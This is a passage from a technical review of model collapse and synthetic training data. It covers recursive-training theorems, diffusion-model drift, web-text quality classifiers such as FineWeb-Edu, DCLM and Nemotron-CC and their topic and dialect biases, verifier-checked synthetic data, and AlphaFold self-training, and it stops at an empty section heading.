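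They also built a counterexample in which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed probability of being badly wrong, however large the sample, even though half of its training data are real. The true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model matches them almost perfectly but assigns a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3, so it sometimes generates a number there. This family of models includes curves with an extremely narrow spike. Placing the spike on that one number raises the likelihood so much that the best-scoring fit includes it, even though this distorts the rest of the curve.

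Barzilai and Shamir call their construction artificial, and they think neural networks approximately meet their conditions. That seems plausible for the smoothness condition. But their theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true data exactly and that training finds the best fit, or nearly the best. These assumptions rule out capacity error and most fitting error.

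Amin and colleagues describe a more ordinary failure, in a setting much like database labeling. A classifier learns yes-or-no labels from accumulating data, and one kind of item is so rare that the first sample has about a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the classifier has to guess its label and may guess wrong. In later rounds, a share α of the labels come from the previous classifier and the rest are true. If α is more than half, the wrong labels for that item can outnumber the right ones forever, with a probability of at least 2α − 1, or 80% when the model supplies 90% of the labels. In that case, more training of the same kind never corrects the error on that item, though the overall error stays tiny because the item is rare.

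This failure can be avoided even at high values of α. Amin and colleagues describe a learning method that compares each new label with the previous classifier's prediction. A label that differs can't have come from that classifier, so it must be true, and the method learns from these disagreements. This works because the model that produced the synthetic labels is known and the real labels in their setting contain no mistakes.

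### What counts as collapse

Researchers looking at the same results can disagree about whether model collapse has occurred because they define it differently, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025). Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already found four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

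Whether the regression with accumulated data collapses depends on the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that it avoids collapse, because its error never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) instead uses the term for an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that standard the regression has collapsed badly after 100 generations, because natural data would have cut the first model's error to about a hundredth, and the regression's error is roughly 160 times that.

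Both definitions are valid. The first suits someone who worries that future models will become useless, and the second suits someone deciding whether generated data can replace real data. Schaeffer and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers state which kind of deterioration they are studying.

### Diffusion models, networks of models and rare images

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines how fresh real data limits the buildup of errors in diffusion models, which are widely used and generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the chains it studies, a share α of each generation's training data is fresh. As long as each generation's own error is small, an error shrinks to (1 − α)²ᵐ of its original size after *m* generations. After ten generations, about 12% of an error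 remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth remains with 50%.

Old errors therefore fade, but each generation adds new ones. If these are always the same size, the formula implies that the accumulated error levels off at about five times that size with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. In simulations with an artificial ten-dimensional distribution, the output kept spreading out over 20 generations with 10% fresh data, blurred but kept its structure with 50%, and remained stable with 90%.

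*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same three authors, shows that output can drift even when every model learns without error. Developers stop the denoising slightly before the end, where the calculation becomes unstable, and this leaves a trace of noise in every image. Over generations, this noise accumulates until the output settles into a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the original data. Fine detail disappears well before coarse structure. Larger samples would not help, because sampling error doesn't cause this drift. Stopping a little later in each successive generation would help, and the paper proves that this removes the compounding if the stopping point approaches the end.

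Models also learn from each other's output. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which arrows run from each model to those that train on its output. They prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that the pattern of arrows determines whether a model collapses. In this theory, a stable source is either nature or a model that never changes after learning from real data. A model that trains only on another model's output can avoid collapse if that other model learns from a stable source. But a model that uses a stable source can still collapse if it also trains on one that learns only from itself, so a company that keeps its own real data may still be harmed by another company's model.

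*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) presents a method for predicting which rare cases will disappear, without running long chains of training. The method measures how a model responds to different numbers of rare examples in a single round of training, then uses the results to calculate what would happen over six rounds. For nine of ten small models, the predicted chance that a rare group would lose at least half of its most typical members was off by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, the average error was 16 points.

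Their experiments with pictures of clothing show that a simple count of each category can be misleading. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Between rounds, the researchers had randomly perturbed some of the generated images, which caused the classifier to label pictures of other things as bags and made the real bags look less typical. Each training set had only 128 images, so the numbers don't transfer to large models, but category counts should be able to mislead there too.

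These results agree fairly well. A closed loop that discards old data loses rare cases, and keeping the old data or adding fresh data limits the damage from sampling error. An error that every generation repeats needs a different remedy, such as changing the procedure or bringing in corrections from outside the loop. The evidence for large language models is mostly indirect, since the largest language model in these experiments had about 200 million parameters.

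### Why accumulation did not protect the databases

Biological databases also keep their old data as they add new data. GenBank keeps old records, and the tested proteins remain in Swiss-Prot. Yet the share of wrong labels rose over time in both of the detailed enzyme studies, which one might not expect if keeping the original data limits the error.

Some of the rise may have had causes other than compounding, but there are also good reasons why the theorems' guarantees would not have applied to the databases.

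Most of the reassuring theorems assume that each model is right on average and differs from the truth only by chance. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik et al., 2024) notes that its results describe only sampling error because all its models are unbiased. The π²/6 limit depends on this assumption. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total squared error is, on average, the sum of the individual squared errors, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum.

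Suppose instead that every model in the accumulating regression shifts its labels by the same small amount *b* in the same direction. Generation *n* moves the weights by *b*/*n*, so the total shift is *b* times 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. It reaches about 1.9*b* after ten generations, 4.2*b* after a hundred and 6.5*b* after a thousand. Accumulation makes the drift very slow but doesn't stop it. In the simplified model of copied labels, the error rate similarly climbs by a few percentage points each time the database grows severalfold.

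Labeling errors are mostly in one direction. A program that mistakes a fuconate dehydratase for a mandelate racemase will make the same mistake with the next fuconate dehydratase, and no other program makes the opposite mistake to offset it.

A regression uses all of its data for every prediction, so the original batch always has some influence. Annotation transfer usually copies the label from the closest match and ignores the rest. Even though the databases kept their original data, a correct, tested record has no effect on a new protein's label if the closest match is a mislabelled copy.

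Finally, genome projects deposited proteins much faster than laboratories could test them, so the share of true labels shrank. In the regression, a shrinking share is harmless if the only error is sampling error, but it matters a great deal if the same bias is repeated in each batch. If a share *a* of every new batch has true labels, the total shift levels off at (1 − a)/a times the repeated bias *b*. This limit is *b* when half of the labels are true, 9*b* when a tenth are, and 99*b* when one in a hundred is.

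Accumulation did protect the databases against the loss of rare cases. In a chain of models that replaces its data each generation, an enzyme class known from a single protein could vanish in one generation. A database keeps the tested record however many wrong copies are added, so a curator who suspects a label can still check the original experiment.

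## Using models to choose which web text to train on

A model can make rare text rarer just by rejecting it from a training set. Most developers of language models start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard the bulk of it. Simple rules do much of this filtering. For the open language model Olmo 3, rules about banned web addresses, excessive capital letters and the like removed 76% of the pool (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A model-based filter then scores the remaining pages.

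### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

FineWeb is a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built it and then selected an educational subset, FineWeb-Edu.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, first scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the prompt's scoring rules, a page earned a point for each criterion it met, starting with "some basic information relevant to educational topics" and ending with outstanding teaching material. The prompt specified school-level knowledge because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

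Scoring all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the group trained a small classifier to imitate Llama. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers, and the classifier predicts the score from a weighted sum of them. The group fitted the weights on 410,000 of Llama's scores and kept the other 50,000 for testing. They ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens, rounded each predicted score to a whole number, and kept the pages with a score of 3 or more. This removed about 91% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face, the company that released FineWeb, also offers a less strictly filtered version with 5.4 trillion tokens.

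The classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. F1 is low if the classifier accepts many pages it should reject or rejects many it should accept. The test treated Llama's scores as correct, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama and does not account for Llama's own mistakes.

Penedo and colleagues also trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a test of school science, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. Guessing gets about 25% on both tests, so these are substantial gains. But the prompt asked for school-level material, so one would expect the largest gain on a school science test. The group had also chosen the threshold by comparing benchmark scores.

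### DCLM, Nemotron-CC and later filters

DCLM, another collection from 2024, also discards about 90% of its pool, but its classifier was trained on examples of good and ordinary text instead of scores. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The ordinary examples were random web pages. The classifier therefore favours pages that read like answers to questions.

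The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers choose quite different pages. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot. At least one classifier rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but both gave that rating to only 10% of them. The DCLM classifier also chose about 22% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's pages, only about twice the overlap expected by chance.

For this reason, Su and colleagues combined classifiers to build NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection. They used DCLM's classifier and two new ones, built like FineWeb-Edu's but trained on scores from other large models. Each classifier sorted the pages by score into 20 groups of equal size, and the researchers gave each page the highest of its three ranks. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers. Models trained on the combined selection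 averaged 59.4% on ten benchmarks, slightly above the 58.0% to 59.0% for models trained on a single classifier's selection.

Besides ranking the text, the researchers took a partly trained model, trained it further on text from each of the 20 groups, and used the results on nine tasks to sort the groups into five quality levels. The levels therefore reflect a measured benefit, but only for the abilities those tasks cover.

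Using each page's highest rank protects unusual pages, because a page needs a high rank from only one classifier. *DataFlow* (2025) describes a stricter design in which text must pass every filter. Suppose each of three filters wrongly rejects 20% of some rare kind of page. If their mistakes are independent, 99% of the rare pages pass at least one filter, but only 51% pass all three. If all three filters reject the same pages, both designs keep 80%. Nemotron-CC's two new classifiers were trained on scores for the same 460,000 pages as FineWeb-Edu's classifier and use the same underlying model, so their errors are probably correlated.

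Newer filters are mostly variations on these designs. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained its filter using, as good examples, 190,000 documents that a language model had written and only 10,000 real web pages, which another model had rated highly. Other filters score several qualities separately. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes one with classifiers for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Developers also reuse some rejected pages by having a model rewrite them, as in *Recycling the Web* (2025). Su and colleagues did this with their lowest-rated text but did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate.

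### Where errors enter

The scoring model may misjudge pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three people score each of 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A higher threshold would correct the error if the model overscored every page by the same amount, but no single threshold can correct it if the model overscores some kinds of page more than others.

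The classifier then adds its own errors. The FineWeb-Edu classifier can read only 512 tokens, a small part of a long article. A classifier of this type also tends to predict a score near the average when it has little evidence. The average is about 1.2, well below the threshold, so on unfamiliar kinds of text it probably wrongly rejects pages more often than it wrongly accepts them.

Classifiers that learn from examples of good text have other problems. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that one classifier used length as a sign of quality, because the good examples were shorter than the web pages. Removing long documents from the good examples didn't fix this, but matching the lengths of the two groups did. The filters it studied even rejected parts of the collections they were supposed to imitate. They still improved some benchmark scores, apparently by removing bad text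 rather than by finding text like the good examples.

One argument for a low threshold is that it removes the worst text but leaves most unusual pages alone. The best threshold also depends on how much computing power is available for training. A developer with little can train only on highly rated text, while one with a lot may run out of such text and have to repeat it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computation, unfiltered Common Crawl would produce better models than any filter it tested. But this could take up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, far more than any known training run, and the test data came from before 2023, when the web contained little AI-written text. For now, the projection is a reason to store rejected pages, but it doesn't justify ending filtering.

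A model trained on filtered text can then score text for the next model, and this has already happened. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), Meta filtered Llama 3's training data with a classifier that had learned from Llama 2's scores. Llama 3 then scored the pages for FineWeb-Edu. Su and colleagues recommend this as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produce better models and better models produce better data. This may well improve average quality, but if one model scores a kind of text too low, the next model trains on less of it and may score it less accurately. None of these papers follows a web filter through several rounds to test for this.

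### Topics, dialects and kinds of source

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb with those in FineWeb-Edu, the subset kept by an educational filter. The filter strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share of business, law, entertainment, travel and property. Some of this shift is what an educational filter should produce, but it becomes a bias when developers treat the educational score as a general measure of quality.

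They also measured how well models trained on each collection predict different kinds of text. The results are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white speakers | 98.5 | 192.4 |
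| Tweets, African American speakers | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on the filtered collection predicted research papers much better, even though the prompt was meant to stop Llama from favouring technical pages. It predicted tweets by both African American and white speakers worse, probably because tweets look nothing like lessons. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by a factor of 2.3 for African American speakers' tweets and 2.0 for white speakers' tweets. The ratio of the first group's perplexity to the second's grew from 2.5 to 3.0. Most of the damage therefore comes from a bias against informal writing, with a smaller additional loss for the dialect. These figures measure how well the trained models predict text, not the share of dialect pages that the filter rejected.

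This bias predates FineWeb-Edu. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examines African American Language in training data, lists several earlier filters that learned to recognise text resembling Wikipedia or books. Both contain little dialect, so a classifier can easily learn to treat standard English as a sign of quality.

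### Do filters favour AI-written text?

This question has become more pressing as the web fills with AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, those with many links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5% on the least central.

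Classifiers used to select web text may rate model-written text more highly. DCLM's classifier learned to separate ordinary web pages from good examples that included many synthetic answers, and 95% of GneissWeb's good examples were model-written. A classifier could partly succeed at this task by recognising the style of a language model.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closest to testing this. They took 100,000 random FineWeb pages and had a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The rewritten pages scored higher on all three classifiers tested. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for the two new ones from Nemotron-CC. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

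The experiment shows that rewording a page can get it past the filter. It is plausible that the filter prefers AI-written text, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because the rewriting also made the pages more like an encyclopedia and may have removed clutter that made them less useful. A better test would compare human-written and model-written pages on the same subjects and in the same style.

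Filters also accept some machine-made text with no value. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) estimates that FineWeb's filters keep 3% of the maze pages in Common Crawl, and reports finding one in the released collection. In one phrase, the page sets the Red Sox against the Dutch and places them "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet the language filter gave it a 98.5% confidence score for English. FineWeb's rules check features such as punctuation and repetition, so nonsense can easily pass them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier might have rejected the page, but the study concludes that checking surface quality cannot replace checking the content or its source.

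### What repeated selection does to a rare kind of text

Suppose a filter keeps 95% of common text and 80% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the pool. After one round, the rare kind's share is 0.84%. If a model then reproduces this mix exactly and the same filter selects from its output, each round multiplies the ratio of rare to common text by 80/95. After five rounds, the rare kind's share is about 0.43%.

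This example assumes that all the text comes from the previous model, but people keep writing new pages. The table compares it with a pool in which 24% of the text comes from the previous model and the rest is new human text, 1% of which is the rare kind. The table also includes a stricter filter, which keeps 10% of common text and 5% of the rare kind.

| Filter and source of text | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
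|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 95% and 80%, all from the previous model | 0.84% | 0.43% | 0.18% |
| Keeps 95% and 80%, 24% from the previous model | 0.84% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Keeps 10% and 5%, all from the previous model | 0.50% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Keeps 10% and 5%, 24% from the previous model | 0.50% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

With plenty of new human text, nearly all the loss happens in the first round. The 24% is only a rough stand-in for the web, where many AI-edited pages are partly human. But the calculation suggests that developers concerned about losing rare text should, for now, worry more about how strict and biased each filter is than about losses compounding across rounds.

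The filter might also get worse with each round, because each new scorer is trained on fewer examples of the rare kind. If it keeps 80% of the rare kind in the first round and then five percentage points less each round, the closed loop ends its fifth round with the rare kind at 0.21% instead of 0.43%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed repeated selection in a more general form. Their model generates several candidates, such as four images for one request, and a user picks one. The chance of picking item *x* is proportional to e<sup>r(x)</sup>, where *r* is a reward that measures how much users like it. The next model learns from the picks. With many candidates per choice, one round changes the probability of an item from p(x) to

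p(x) × e<sup>r(x)</sup> / (average of e<sup>r</sup> over all items)

An item with twice the average e<sup>r</sup> therefore doubles its share. The paper proves that the average of e<sup>r</sup> rises every round by an amount that depends on how much e<sup>r</sup> varies between items. The rise stops only when all remaining items have the same reward. If nothing new enters the loop, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward items that the first model could produce. This happens more slowly when there are fewer candidates per choice.

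Mixing real data into every round keeps the output within a limited distance of the real data, although it still shifts towards what users like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this shift in an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object. Airplanes had the highest reward, and the model produced more of them with each round. Adding real photographs brought the proportions closer to the original.

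Both papers keep the reward fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets it change along with the model, which is closer to a flywheel in which each model trains the next scorer. The preferences can then drift, so the loop may settle on a result that the original judges would not have chosen. Real data still stabilises the loop, and the paper offers a method for choosing which real data to add and how much.

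Keeping the old data works well when sampling error is the only problem, but it may not be enough when the new data is also filtered. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied Gaussian models that train on all the data so far. Without selection and with 200 samples per generation, about 99% of the expected variance remains, no matter how many generations follow. But if each generation keeps only the new samples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero.

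After *t* generations, a new batch is about 1/*t* of the data. If selection always makes the new batch's variance smaller than the existing data's by a proportion ψ, the total variance falls by a fraction of about ψ/*t*. These reductions add up without limit, so the variance shrinks toward zero, roughly as *t*<sup>−ψ</sup>. For a bell curve already centred on the target, a filter that keeps the closest half of new samples leaves about 14% of the original variance after ten generations and 2% after a hundred.

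Qiao and colleagues were considering institutions such as hospitals, which might judge synthetic records by comparing them with their own few patients. A record that resembles another hospital's patients then looks like an error. They propose building a joint reference from several institutions without sharing the raw records, and in their experiments this reduced the loss of variety. Web filters don't select for closeness to a single point, and new human text keeps arriving, so the theorem doesn't predict that web collections will collapse. But it does imply that an archive of old data protects much less against a biased filter than against sampling error.

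A related problem affects the choice of variables. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when researchers with thousands of measurements per sample keep only those most closely related to the outcome before fitting a model. If earlier models supply the outcomes, the ranking of measurements drifts and useful ones drop out. In data with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, this made the final model less accurate even when it was trained on the real outcomes, because information it needed had already been removed. Using real outcomes for a fixed share of the samples reduced the problem. A document filter has a similar effect, since a model can't learn a fact that appears only in pages the filter removed.

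### Rejected pages and separate thresholds

When a model wrongly rejects a web page, no one can find the mistake by inspecting the training set, because the page isn't there. This makes the error harder to catch than a wrong label in a protein database, which a biologist can see, compare with the sequence, and dispute.

A wrongly removed page is usually still in Common Crawl, so developers can find the error by examining what they discarded. Penedo and colleagues did this with a different kind of filter, which removed near-duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots. It discarded up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, but to their surprise, their models barely improved. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed. The model trained on the removed text was better, and the kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent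 lists of keywords. Without this comparison, they might have blamed something other than the filter. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

Filters might wrongly reject less text if they used separate thresholds for different kinds of text. Schnoes and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different enzyme families. A single threshold also works poorly for educational scores, since a good page about film may score lower than a mediocre one about biology. If a filter kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages in each subject instead of every page that scored above 3, the mix of subjects would stay the same however many times developers repeated the selection.

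Laboratories have tested some members of each enzyme family, and the scores of those members show where a threshold should go. Nobody has a comparable set of web pages that certainly belong in a training set. Su and colleagues trained a model on each group of pages, which is a possible substitute, but repeating this for every subject would take a lot of compute and depend on benchmarks that cover few subjects. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, takes the simpler approach of applying DCLM's classifier only to web pages, with an extremely low threshold, and cleaning up other sources with rules written for each one.

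Filtering can also leave too little text in small categories. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested filters on text in several languages. When the filters kept only 10% of the Arabic text, so little remained that the researchers had to repeat it ten times to train their model.

Setting a separate threshold for each category would also leave biases within the category. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subjects and found that rewriting raised the average score in every subject. A separate threshold for sports would keep more sports pages, but if the classifier scores encyclopedic prose higher, it would still reject pages that fans wrote in dialect. Keeping those pages would also require a threshold for dialect and a classifier that can reliably recognise it.

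## Synthetic data that is checked before training

A web filter can only choose among existing pages. Developers who generate their own data can have a model produce many answers to each question, discard those that fail a check, and generate more until they have enough. The verifier, which accepts or rejects the answers, may be a test, a program, a person or another model.

Checking synthetic data before training can work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Few people can find the factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. So a model that is right only half the time can supply training data that is right much more often, if the verifier catches enough of its mistakes.

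### The share of correct answers after checking

Suppose a share *p* of the generated answers are correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *f*. The share of correct answers in the data it keeps is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose half of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.1), 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If *f* is 0.6, only 60% are correct, which is little better than the 50% without a check. Accepting every correct answer would raise the 60% to just 62.5%, while halving *f* to 0.3 would raise it to 75%.

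In the formula, *f* is the rate at which the verifier accepts this particular generator's mistakes. Suppose a developer tests a verifier on wrong answers from many sources, and it accepts 10% of them, along with 90% of correct answers. The verifier seems to be 90% accurate. But if it was trained on the same data as the generator, their errors may be correlated, and it may accept 60% of the generator's mistakes. If half of the generator's answers are correct, the kept data are then 60% correct instead of 90%.

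A cruder verifier whose mistakes are unrelated to the generator's would do better. If it accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, it is right only 75% of the time, but 78% of the answers it keeps are correct. Adding a second verifier also helps more when its errors are unrelated to the first's. If two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, 99% of the answers that both accept are correct. If the second always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 90%.

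Correlation matters even more when developers repeat the process. Suppose each new model is right exactly as often as its training data, and the verifier has an *s* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.6. If the verifier errs at random, so that it may accept a wrong answer in one round and reject it in the next, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five. If it always makes the same mistakes, the first round removes every answer it can reject, and the share stays at 60% in later rounds.

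### Which verifiers are most independent

This table lists common verifiers roughly in order of independence from the generator, starting with the most independent:

| Verifier | What it checks the answer against | A wrong answer it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | A physical measurement | A protein function that occurs in the test tube but not in the cell |
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic, applied to every step | A valid proof of a badly worded statement |
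| Program tests | Expected outputs for chosen inputs | A program that fails only on other inputs |
| A different model | Patterns in that model's training data | A mistake common in both models' training data |
| The same model | Its own learned patterns | A mistake it makes consistently |

The order can change with the details. For example, if a model writes the tests for its own programs, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the programs, which would make them hardly more independent than the model itself.

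Experiments are also slow, while a computer can check millions of proofs or programs. This is one reason developers have used checked synthetic data so much in mathematics and coding. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, describe accept-or-reject filtering as a core part of systems such as DeepSeek-Coder, a model for writing programs. They note that many important kinds of training lack such reliable checks. They also write that developers increasingly train frontier models on synthetic data, but they don't estimate how much.

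### Checking against collapse

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked how good a verifier must be to prevent collapse. They use "collapse" to mean that a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated it.

A theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels and have unlimited training data. Let *s* be the share of correct labels that the checker keeps and *f* the share of wrong labels that it keeps. If the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + f/s), the new classifier makes the best possible predictions, and if it is above, the classifier always makes the opposite predictions. At the threshold, half of the kept labels are correct. Without any checking, *f* equals *s* and the threshold is 50%. With an *s* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.1, it rises to 90%, so even a generator that is wrong 85% of the time would be good enough.

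This is surprisingly optimistic, and it depends on the errors being random. Yi and colleagues object that the theory treats synthetic data as true labels with independent noise added. Under that assumption, if most labels are correct overall, most are also correct for every kind of item. But if the generator and the verifier make the same systematic error on one kind of item, most of the kept labels for that kind can be wrong even when 90% of all kept labels are right.

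Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which describe how a matrix stretches space. Ordinary software can calculate these easily, so the researchers could check every answer. They first trained a generator on 200,000 examples, and it came within 1% of the right answer for about 20% of matrices. They then trained new transformers from scratch on up to 10 million of its answers.

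Without checking, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much training data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tried noisy verifiers, which accepted all the correct answers and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model outperformed the generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. At that point, by the formula, only about a third of the new model's training answers were correct.

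Feng and colleagues think this agrees with their theory. But for a generator that is right 20% of the time, the theorem would require the verifier to reject about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Checking seems to have worked better than the theory predicts, perhaps because the model can still learn from an answer that is off by 2%.

In a simulation with a weak verifier, the model did best with about 10,000 checked examples and got worse with more. Additional data reduces random error, but it also makes the model follow the verifier's consistent mistakes more closely.

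### Many rounds with an imperfect verifier

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when checking and retraining continue for many rounds. They used linear regression, with a verifier that has its own estimate of the correct weights. The verifier accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the one its estimate predicts, and each new model trains only on the accepted examples.

Checking removes outlying answers, which reduces the random error left over from the first model's small sample. It also pulls the model toward the verifier's estimate, which may be wrong. The paper proves that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, regardless of the original data. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

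The model can therefore improve at first and then get worse. Suppose its first estimate is 1 too high, the verifier's is 0.2 too low, and each round moves the model's estimate halfway to the verifier's. The model's error falls to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0.05, by which point its estimate is too low. The error then grows to 0.125 in the fourth round and eventually approaches 0.2. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have a better model than one who continued, but it would be hard to know when to stop without an independent measure of the truth.

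Yi and colleagues found early gains of this kind in a model that draws handwritten digits. The model first trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the model's drawings of each digit, and the model retrained on them. The researchers selected within each digit so that the easiest digits to draw would not crowd out the others.

They scored the drawings by how much they differed statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. The best retrained model scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without checks severely degraded the drawings. But the verifier was trained on all 60,000 images, so it indirectly passed on information about images that were not in the generator's training data. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some made the model worse. Even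 the best verifier tended to reject variants that were harder to draw, much as a web filter can reject unusual pages.

The group also had a small language model write news summaries for 15 rounds. When the verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, the model's scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without the verifier, they stayed near their starting level. Here too, the verifier used data that the generator lacked, since it compared each summary with a human-written one.

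### AlphaFold 2 and its own predictions

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own predictions. The developers first trained the model on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. Finally, they trained the same kind of model from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and the experimental structures. Predictions made up 75% of the mixture, according to a review, *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*.

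The developers also made the second round harder. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure partly from an alignment of its sequence with related ones. During retraining, the developers cropped proteins and left out some of the related sequences, so the new model often had to predict the same structure from less information and couldn't simply repeat what the first model had done. The paper reports that this retraining considerably improved accuracy.

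*SimpleFold* (2025) reports results for a similar procedure in a different model, which has about 700 million parameters. The scores below compare that model's predictions with experimental structures for two sets of test proteins, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data | CASP14, 70 proteins | CAMEO22, 183 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures only | 0.606 | 0.785 |
| With its own predictions, one round | 0.644 | 0.798 |
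| With its own predictions, two rounds | 0.649 | 0.805 |
| With predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold | 0.680 | 0.829 |

Two rounds of self-training improved results about half as much as using the predictions of two established models. On CASP14, nearly all of the improvement from self-training came in the first round. The second round added only 0.005 on 70 proteins, which could easily be chance.

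Although *SimpleFold* selected its own most confident predictions, experiments provided an indirect but independent check. The part of the model that estimated confidence had learned only from experimental structures, where the model's predictions could be compared with measurements, and it could apply what it had learned to new proteins.

Self-training on protein function labels is riskier, because a model that predicts these labels can be confident in a mistake that databases often repeat. It could still work if the confidence estimate were based on proteins whose functions have been tested, but these are few and unevenly spread across protein families.

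### Tests that accept wrong programs

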